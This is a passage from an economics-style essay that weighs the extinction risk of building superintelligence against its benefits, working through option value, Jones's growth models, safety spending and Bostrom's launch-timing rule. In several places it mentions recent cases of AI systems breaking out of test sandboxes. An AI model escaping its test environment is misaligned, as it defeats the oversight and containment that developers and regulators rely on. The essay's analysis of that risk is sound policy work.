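Even someone who will bet only once may be able to choose when. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop wild land. She can develop it later if she waits, but she can't restore the wilderness once it's developed. If she expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, she should develop it now only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by some margin. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace every unknown quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Both arguments apply even to planners who don't dislike risk.

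A small example shows where the extra value comes from. Suppose the status quo is worth 1, a successful superintelligence 2, and extinction 0, so the break-even risk is 50%. Developers think their design is equally likely to carry a 5% or a 65% risk of extinction. The average risk is 35%, so building now is worth 0.65 × 2, or 1.30. A planner who compared this only with never building, which is worth 1, would build.

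Now suppose that a period of research would reveal which risk is the true one. If it is 5%, the developers build and get 0.95 × 2, or 1.90. If it is 65%, building would be worth only 0.70, so they abstain and keep 1. The average of 1.90 and 1 is 1.45, which is 0.15 more than building now. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. All of it comes from the 65% case, in which the developers avoid a launch they would otherwise have made. If the delay reduces the value of success by a twentieth, waiting is worth about 1.40 and is still the better choice.

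Option value doesn't always favour waiting, because information is valuable only if it could change the decision. If the worse of the two risks were 45% instead of 65%, the developers would build whatever the research showed, and waiting would only delay them. The research must also be reliable. Suppose it identifies the right risk only 80% of the time. A design that passes then still has a 17% risk, and a design that fails has a 53% risk. Allowing for the delay, waiting is worth about 1.29, slightly less than building at once. A pause that produces a mediocre test may therefore be worse than no pause, even for someone who thinks there is an even chance that the design is very dangerous.

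A planner can account for all of this and still use expected value. If she lists "wait, then decide" among her options and calculates its expected value, she will include the option value automatically. She misses it only if she considers just two options, building now and never building.

### Does society learn by waiting or by building?

The example assumed that research alone would reveal the danger. Economists who model dangerous technologies disagree about this assumption, and their position on it largely determines whether they recommend caution or speed.

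In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if these come to light, some sectors can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused. The model assumes that society learns about this risk as time passes, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology.

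They illustrate this with a numerical example. They assume a 20% chance at the start that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. They also assume that half of the sectors using the new technology can't give it up after a disaster, and that the harm in each sector is one to five times its output. The best plan is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

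If the new technology's output grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth lengthens the wait for two reasons. It makes the eventual damage larger, and it makes a year's delay a smaller loss relative to the technology's total value, because more of that value lies in the distant future. With the 4% discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, one year's output is about 1/71 of the total discounted value at the lower growth rate and only 1/500 at the higher one. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

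This is an interesting answer to people who say that superintelligence would be too wonderful to postpone. But the household in the model lives forever, so nobody dies while it waits. The economy also continues after the disaster, and half of the affected sectors recover, so the model doesn't cover extinction. And years without a disaster are reassuring only if the danger would have become visible by now, which is doubtful for superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet.

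Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the idea that harms reveal themselves while nobody uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to surface. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. With nothing to learn, society should adopt AI only if μ is below b/d. If it can learn by doing and can reverse its choice, it should adopt AI fully whenever

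μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its own proof give a plus.) With b at 1, d at 4 and δ at 0.9, the threshold rises from 25% to 39%. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 35% should therefore adopt AI even though he expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. If it proves harmless, he can go on using it, and that prospect is worth about 0.59.

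| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more now | Optimists adopt less now, and pessimists may adopt more |
| In the laboratory | No effect | Optimists adopt less now, and pessimists do not change |

The table gives the effect of learning in each of Gans's cases. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI even with no hope of learning. When adoption is irreversible and people learn by doing, the prospect of learning should lead optimists to start with less AI and pessimists to start with more. With the same numbers, an optimist who puts the chance of harm at 20% should start at about 69% of full use instead of 100%, while a pessimist who puts it at 27% should start at about 45% instead of zero.

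Gans's argument for speed concerns ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and doesn't extend to extinction. In his model, a planner who discovers the harm in the first period can stop in the second, but no planner would survive extinction to do so. Learning by doing can help prevent extinction only if smaller failures come first, such as the recent cases of AI systems breaking out of their test environments.

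Some economists favor a compromise. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts that harms from AI are likely to be hard to reverse and prefers many small experiments to a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators first decide whether an algorithm needs testing in a sandbox (a restricted trial before public release), then use the results to release or withdraw it. This is sensible for systems that stay in the sandbox, but the recent break-outs are evidence that some don't.

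In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They model a firm that can scale its technology up but never back down. Both scaling and time spent at a fixed scale reveal something about the danger. The regulator knows no more than the firm, and probably less, and she can't be sure how much the firm cares about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that she should set an adaptive speed limit, capping how far the technology may grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

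The regulator sets the cap at the speed she would choose if she controlled the technology herself. The firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it is generally keener to go ahead. If it goes slower than the cap, it must have a reason for caution that would be good enough for society too. No other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case, and among the rules that give an equally good one, this is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommended a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

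Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be for AI. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before the break-outs became public, but their point about learning still holds, because nobody could have studied how today's systems behave under testing if developers had stopped in 2023.

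Society learns about the dangers of AI both by building systems and by waiting, and the balance changes as the systems become more powerful. Building is a good way to find out what goes wrong while failures are survivable, and people learn comparatively little by waiting, since the systems they need to understand don't exist yet. Once the next system might be fatal, building it is the most dangerous way to find out, and anything people can learn during a pause becomes much more valuable. A pause also gives them time for safety research, which could lower the risk. But nobody knows how close that point is.

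### When both choices can end in ruin

Nassim Taleb and four co-authors defend a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They separate ordinary harm, which people can weigh against benefits, from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover. Someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so no benefit can compensate for the risk. If an action might cause ruin on a global scale, they want its supporters to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread across the planet, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident stays local. Superintelligence seems to fit their conditions better than genetically modified crops do.

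Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that acting and not acting both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. Taleb and his co-authors partly avoid this objection by limiting their rule to risks of ruin. But declining to build superintelligence could also lead to ruin, if humanity then faced other extinction risks that superintelligence would have removed.

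Suppose that humanity without superintelligence has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. This is also a repeated bet, and the chance of surviving 500 years is 61%. Now suppose that building superintelligence carries a one-time 10% risk of extinction and then lowers the yearly risk to 0.01%. The chance of surviving 500 years is then 86%, and building is safer over any period longer than about 117 years. The reasoning of Taleb and his co-authors implies that people should worry more about the repeated risk than the single one.

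These numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that superintelligence would make everything else safer. It also gives little reason to hurry. At the same yearly risk, a 20-year delay adds only about 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction, so it would improve the odds of long-run survival if it cut the launch risk from 10% to 7%. The ruin argument is therefore strong against an open-ended series of launches and fairly strong against launching early. It can't settle whether to build at all, because that requires comparing the chance of ruin if we build with the chance if we don't, and the principle was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

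### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

Some people will feel that all these calculations have been too generous to gambling, because expected value gives a 10% chance of disaster exactly a tenth of the weight of a certain one. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may care more about the worst outcomes than their probabilities suggest. A choice with two possible outcomes has the expected value

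worst + (chance of the better outcome) × (better − worst).

Buchak allows a person to replace the chance in this formula with a weight that depends on that chance. A cautious person might square the chance, so that a 50% chance of something better counts as only 25%.

If the chance of survival is squared, building superintelligence is worth (1 − p)² × V₁, and the break-even risk becomes 1 − √(V₀/V₁), provided V₀ is certain. When success is worth twice the status quo, squaring lowers the break-even risk from 50% to 29%. With Bostrom's ratio of 35 to 1, it lowers the risk from 97% to 83%. So when the prize is this large, even a strong dislike of risk lowers the break-even point less than one might expect.

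Many decision theorists reject Buchak's rule because it breaks the principle that if two options have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. People who follow her rule will also sometimes turn down free information because it might mislead them into a worse choice, an odd consequence that Buchak accepts. So someone who wants to be cautious about superintelligence in her way can't automatically rely on Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting.

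The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2024) denies that giving extra weight to bad outcomes favours preventing extinction in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* He points out that a very long and miserable future would be worse than extinction, and that most efforts to save humanity from extinction make such a future a little more likely too.

In a simplified version of his argument, a long happy future is worth 100, extinction 0, and a long miserable future −100. If humanity survives, its future has a 70% chance of being happy and a 30% chance of being miserable. The expected value of survival is therefore 40, far better than extinction. But squaring the 70% chance gives 0.49, which lowers the value of survival to −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, so a cautious person should prefer extinction. Pettigrew does not recommend this. He thinks morality requires some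 aversion to risk, and he presents the result as a problem for people who prioritize preventing extinction because of the value of the far future.

The result depends heavily on how likely the miserable future is. If its chance is 10%, survival is worth 62 even with squaring, and the preference reverses only when the chance rises above about 29%. Many people would find that figure far too pessimistic, though few could say what the right one is. A cautious person who opposes superintelligence because it might kill everyone should also ask whether it makes permanent tyranny more or less likely. If more likely, caution is a further reason not to build it, but if less likely, the same caution could favour building it, even at some risk of extinction.

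## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

The break-even formula requires an estimate of how much better the future would be with superintelligence than without it. If the main benefit is that people get richer faster, economists can estimate this. Jones did so in *The AI Dilemma*, released as a working paper in 2023 and published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2024. The risk he finds worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and that rate has little to do with AI.

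### When to switch it off

In Jones's model, society can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces extinction at a hazard rate δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies this further by assuming that everything happens at once, so society chooses T, immediately learns whether it has survived, and if so enjoys the higher consumption forever.

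Let u(c) be how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, with death at zero. For N people and a discount rate ρ, the expected value of the choice is

e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ.

Dividing by ρ adds up an endless series of equally good years, each of which counts for slightly less than the one before.

Now suppose the AI has been running for a while and society is considering one more year. For each person, that year brings a chance δ of losing a life worth u(c) a year, so the expected loss is δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by about g × c. If u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption, the gain is g × c × u′(c). The extra year is worthwhile as long as the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means

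u(c) / (c × u′(c)) ≤ g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should run the AI until that value rises to g/δ, and then stop.

N and ρ cancel because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. If there are twice as many people, extinction kills twice as many, but growth also makes twice as many rich. Similarly, a longer future increases both what extinction would destroy and how long prosperity would last without it. This is surprising, because people who worry about extinction often stress how large the future could be. The two terms cancel only because Jones assumes here that AI is the sole source of growth and that the gains and losses begin at the same time.

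### What a year of life is worth

American government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not what they would accept in exchange for dying. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones divides the $10 million by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000.

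He supposes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. If the extinction hazard is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life, now worth six years of consumption, is worth ten. If the hazard is 2%, g/δ is 5, and society should never switch the AI on because a year of life is already worth more than that. Society should run the AI only if the hazard is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

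How long it takes for the value of life to rise from six to ten depends on risk aversion, γ. The table gives Jones's results for a hazard of 1%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches ten when c is e⁴, or about 55. Consumption takes 40 years to grow that much at 10% a year, and the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from further purchases, such as the fourth flat-screen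 television Jones mentions in his lecture slides.

Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", and the choice between them determines whether society uses the AI at all. But the results for γ of 2 and 3 don't depend much on these rates. With γ at 2, the total extinction risk that society should accept never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the values of g and δ, and with γ at 3 it never exceeds 2.9%. A lower hazard rate means society can run the AI for longer, but the extra consumption soon becomes worth too little to justify continuing.

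Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, a safer AI justifies a larger total risk, which is rather alarming. If the AI has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction each year, logarithmic utility implies that society should run it for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. As the annual risk approaches zero, the acceptable total risk approaches 63%. This seems a good reason to doubt that logarithmic utility describes what is good for people when their wealth changes so enormously.

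*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what it would gain by harming or helping them. This objection could justify a lower δ, but it wouldn't change the rule for when to stop.

### Why infinite wealth isn't worth much

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, u(c) is 7 − 1/c, so a year at today's standard of living is worth 6. Ten times the consumption would raise that to 6.9. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, a sixth more than today, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

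That comparison assumes that people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. Jones also compares AI with an economy that grows at 2% a year without it. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, and adopting it exposes everyone to a one-time risk of extinction. He sets yearly mortality at 1% and the discount rate, after an allowance for births, at another 1%. Ordinary growth would bring people much of the way to the limit anyway, which halves the break-even risk for infinite wealth to 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year would justify a risk of 4.9%, so making growth infinite adds only about two percentage points.

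| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The table gives the break-even risk in each case. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. With γ at 1.5, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of exactly one in six for infinite consumption.

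In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden (2024) credits the economist Philip Trammell with a good objection to the limit. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't have bought modern medicine or electronics, so the best life that money can buy gets better as people invent things, and superintelligence might invent a great many. If its inventions raised the limit from 7 to 14, the break-even risk in the simple comparison with today would rise from 14% to 57%. Estimates of how people value more of today's goods can't rule this out, because they contain no information about goods that don't exist yet.

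### Lives against lives

Better medicine changes the results far more than faster growth does. Jones supposes that AI halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, the break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the work, calls this a trade of "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

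Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra televisions do. In Jones's model, mortality and the discount rate together reduce the weight of each later year by 2%, so the whole future is worth 50 times as much as a single year (1/0.02). Halving mortality lowers that rate to 1.5% and raises the multiple to about 67, an increase of a third. That gain alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 25%, whatever the value of γ.

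Jones then repeats the infinite-consumption case with a much lower discount rate, to see what happens when the distant future counts for more.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Usual discounting | Usual discounting, half the mortality | Less discounting | Less discounting, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

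If AI brings only wealth, caring more about the future makes people more cautious, because a disaster would destroy more. If AI also halves mortality, they should accept an extinction risk of over 90%. This second result includes more than what longer lives are worth to the people living them. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so halving mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the additional people. In another example, where the number of births each year stays constant, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%.

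Houlden shows that if additional people count in full, each percentage point of yearly population growth caused by AI offsets one percentage point of yearly extinction risk. An AI with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone would then never be worth switching off if it also made the population grow by 1% a year. Under the same assumption, harsimony finds that a society would accept a 52% risk of extinction if AI raised population growth from 1% to 2%. The figure falls to 8% if additional people have sharply diminishing value. Few people who favour curing cancer do so because they think a larger population would make up for a risk of extinction.

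### Growth without AI, and a pause for safety

Jones's simple model exaggerates the case for running AI because it assumes that all growth stops when society switches AI off. Houlden instead assumes that the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. In this version, AI contributes only eight of the ten percentage points of growth, and a disaster destroys a future in which people would have become richer even without AI.

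If society is more risk averse, AI may not be worth using at all. Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 4%, the hazard is 1%, and a year at today's standard of living is again worth 6. The extra growth from the first year of AI is worth about 1.3 in total, while the expected loss from the risk is about 1.6. In Jones's version, the same society would have run the AI for four and a half years. When AI raises growth to 30% a year, ordinary growth affects the answer much less.

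Houlden also asks whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. If growth under AI is 30%, the pause helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. The gain can reach 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. The people least bothered by risk benefit most from a pause because they would go on to run the AI for decades, and over that time a small cut in the yearly hazard spares them a good deal of risk.

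If the hazard falls by 10% for each year of pausing, a 5-year pause cuts it from 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. Houlden first found that such pauses were best only under weak risk aversion or a low discount rate. In August 2025 he announced that an error in his code had made it miss the best solutions. The corrected version finds pauses worthwhile in more cases, but it still assumes that safety improves simply because time passes. Houlden warns that a pause without safety research would achieve little. In Gan's newer model, how fast the hazard falls depends on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured.

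### What should people pay for safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to fight Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

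In Jones's main case, AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent removes half of the remaining removable risk. He concludes that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In his 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of them. These figures are based only on the interests of people now alive. If people also cared about a future generation as large as their own, the 15.8% would rise to 29.5%.

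These amounts look much too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be that Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times too valuable compared with the spending.

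Correcting this has the same effect on the answer as making the extinction risk ten times smaller. The 15.8% is therefore right for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% that Jones recommends for a 0.5% risk is right for a 5% risk. For a 1% risk, the best amount in his main case is zero.

Jones's advice to spend heavily still holds for anyone who accepts the median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, or Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, if safety spending works as well as Jones assumes. Smaller amounts are easy to defend even if the risk is low. In his slides, Jones suggests a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, which is about $300 per American. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if each year's spending lowers the chance of extinction by one in 33,000. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than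 anything we're spending now". That seems true even if 8% of GDP is the wrong figure.

### If the danger comes first

In both of Jones's growth models, growth speeds up as soon as society takes the risk. His later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), casts doubt on this. It argues that the economy is like a chain whose weak links are the tasks machines can't yet do, so large gains have to wait until almost all of these tasks are automated. But a single broken link can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that excels at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The dangers may therefore come before the large gains.

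Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of automation in which these bottlenecks delay explosive growth by 75 years, according to a summary from Princeton. If the extinction risk comes at launch and infinite wealth arrives 75 years later, the break-even risk with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to about 0.4%. It falls because people would be more than four times as rich by then even without AI, and discounting shrinks the remaining gain.

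Many people in the AI industry expect a delay much shorter than 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. If the industry is right, the break-even risk moves back towards 7%. Someone who expects a fast and dangerous launch but slow economic gains can't use growth to justify the danger. They would have to justify it by the medical benefits, and new treatments may face their own bottlenecks, such as clinical trials.

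### One value of life for everyone

Jones's planner acts for a society of identical people, each with the average American's consumption. With γ at 2, the average American values a year of life at six years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes half as much values it at only two and a half years of theirs. If running the AI carried a 2% risk of extinction each year, the average American would refuse to switch it on, but the person who consumes half as much would want to run it for more than five years and accept a total extinction risk of about 10%. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's concern that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also tolerate more risk than most people do.

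In practice, no planner exists who could switch the AI off after 4.5 years. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because it expects the others to race regardless. His results are therefore about what a society should want, and he cautions that they are not predictions or prescriptions.

The $10 million figure is also a weak basis for judging such large gambles. It comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death may not have $1 million to pay to avoid a one-in-ten chance. Jones uses the figure only to fix the value of life at today's level of consumption. The rest of the curve depends on γ, so the same $10 million is consistent with accepting a 33% risk or a 2% risk.

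People who accept a small risk to their own lives expect their families and everyone else to carry on if they die, but extinction would kill everyone. If people thought that dying along with everyone else was twice as bad as dying alone, a year of life in Jones's rule would be worth twelve years of consumption instead of six, and society would refuse the AI even at a hazard of 1%.

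## What does delay cost the people alive today?

The simplest argument against delay is that superintelligence might save some of the 170,000 people who die every day. That is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive each year, so anyone who wants to postpone superintelligence to protect human lives has to count these deaths too.

Suppose that successfully building superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die. This is a generous assumption, since it includes people who die in wars and car crashes. Under it, 0.75% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points saves the same number on average, so a year's delay breaks even if safety work during that year lowers the risk by that much. For a single day's delay to break even, that day's work has to lower the risk by about one in 49,000.

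The true figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died anyway if the system had been launched at once. If the risk is 20%, a fifth of them would have, so a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.6 percentage points. That is 3% of the total risk, which seems a modest goal for a year of research. But if the risk is already down to 1%, research would have to remove about three quarters of it in a year to justify the wait. The daily death toll is therefore a good reason to launch before a system is perfectly safe, but not while it is still very dangerous.

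Even if cures took time to reach people after the launch, a year's delay would still cause about a year's worth of deaths, but later and among different people. If treatments took ten years to arrive, the delay would cause no additional deaths in the first ten years after the original launch date. In the eleventh year, people would die who would otherwise have just received their treatment.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

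Counting deaths ignores how much longer the people saved would live, so Bostrom counts years of life instead. His build-or-never model assumes people would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more if it is built and goes well, which puts the break-even risk at 97%.

The 40 years is a life expectancy at birth of about 73 minus the world's median age of a little over 30, rounded. Bostrom gets the 1,400 years by assuming that medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so someone who always faced that risk would live for an average of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. He considers this estimate conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

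In his general formula, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. The formula also accounts for improvements in quality of life, but making life twice as good raises the break-even risk only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which success adds 20 years to the 40 that people have left. The break-even risk is then 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also becomes twice as good. The 33.3% figure is a better test of the method than the 97%, because 20 extra years are easier to imagine than 1,360. By this method, people should accept almost a one-in-three chance of dying at once, along with everyone they know, in return for 20 more years of life. Few people would take that bet, which suggests that adding up years leaves out something they care about.

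### When should people stop waiting?

The build-or-never model leaves out the option of waiting for a safer design, so Bostrom adds safety progress, s, the proportional rate at which further work lowers the launch risk each year. The best launch date then depends on both how quickly the risk falls and how likely people are to die while waiting.

To find the best moment, consider someone deciding whether to wait one more year. She has a chance m₀ of dying during that year. This costs her the long life only if the launch would have gone well, so her expected loss is m₀ × (1 − p) of a long life. Meanwhile, safety work lowers the risk by s × p, which adds the same amount to her chance of getting the long life. She also gets to live the year itself, and one year is a fraction m₁ of a life that lasts 1/m₁ years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

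s × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

As p falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The two are equal, and she should stop waiting, when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(s + m₀).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's death rates put this threshold at about 0.024/0.125, or 19%. His Appendix A contains the same rule, solved for the date:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

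where p₀ is today's risk and r is the continuous version of the yearly rate, −ln(1 − 0.1), or about 10.5%. If today's risk is 50%, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. The two versions agree.

For anyone who can wait, the 19% threshold is a much better guide than the 97% one, which leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose today's risk is 60%. Launching at once gives people 560 years on average and never launching gives them 40, so an immediate launch is far better under the build-or-never model. But waiting about 11 years for the risk to fall to 19% gives them roughly 870 years.

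How long people would live after a successful launch also has very little effect on the best time to launch. If success gave people a million years instead of 1,400, the threshold would rise by little more than half a percentage point. A longer life would make dying in the launch and dying before it worse by the same proportion.

How fast safety improves matters more. If today's risk is 50%, the best choice in Bostrom's tables is to launch at once when safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, because too many people would die before the odds improved much. The best wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, 3.9 years if it removes 50%, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%. Someone who thinks alignment research is very slow can therefore favor launching early, provided that only people alive today count and the risk isn't already extremely high.

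### Too many deaths in the model

Bostrom's yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, would mean about 570,000 deaths a day, more than three times the toll he cites. He gets this rate by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, regardless of age. The average of 40 remaining years is about right, but most of the deaths will happen decades from now, and his model puts many of them in the next few years.

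This doesn't affect the build-or-never result, which depends only on the average, but it greatly affects the timing. With the actual death rate of 0.75% and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch threshold falls from 19% to about 6%.

An annual death rate of 0.75% is too low for a long wait, because the people now alive will grow older. If the rate stayed constant, they would live another 133 years on average. A rough correction is to start at 0.75% and add 0.063 percentage points every year, which brings the average down to 40 years. The table compares the three assumptions.

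| Yearly death rate | Wait if today's risk is 20% | Risk at launch | Wait if today's risk is 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 8 months | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 0.75%, constant | 11 years | 6% | 20 years | 6% |
| 0.75%, rising | 7 years | 10% | 13 years | 12% |

The last row is only a sketch, but it should be closer to the truth than the other two. At a 20% risk, the delay in that row is seven years rather than months. Nearly 7% of the people now alive would die in that time. Even so, the share who could expect to survive a launch would rise from 80% to 84.5%, because the launch would be much safer.

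So Bostrom's launch dates are probably several years too early by his own standard, the life expectancy of people now alive. But the correction doesn't always favour waiting. If today's risk were 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, an immediate launch would be best in all three rows unless safety work removed more than 10% of the risk each year.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

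Bostrom next adds a discount rate of 3% a year, then a life that is twice as good after success, and finally some aversion to risk. The table gives his results for safety progress of 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and every row uses the 2.5% death rate he assumes.

| Added assumption | Today's risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
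| 3% discount rate | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion, γ = 0.26 | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting delays the launch in the second row because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while the danger is immediate. It has an even larger effect on the choice between building now and never building. At 3% a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as a life of 40, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. If safety work makes no progress and the risk is 50%, the best choice in the discounted model is never to launch, whereas without discounting it is best to launch at once even if the risk is 95%.

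If life after success is much better, however, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person doesn't like to put off good years. If life is twice as good, a 3% discount rate raises the launch threshold from 19% to about 25%, whereas if life is no better, it lowers the threshold to 15%. Bostrom also shows that, at this discount rate and pace of safety work, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching at once if the risk were above about 34%.

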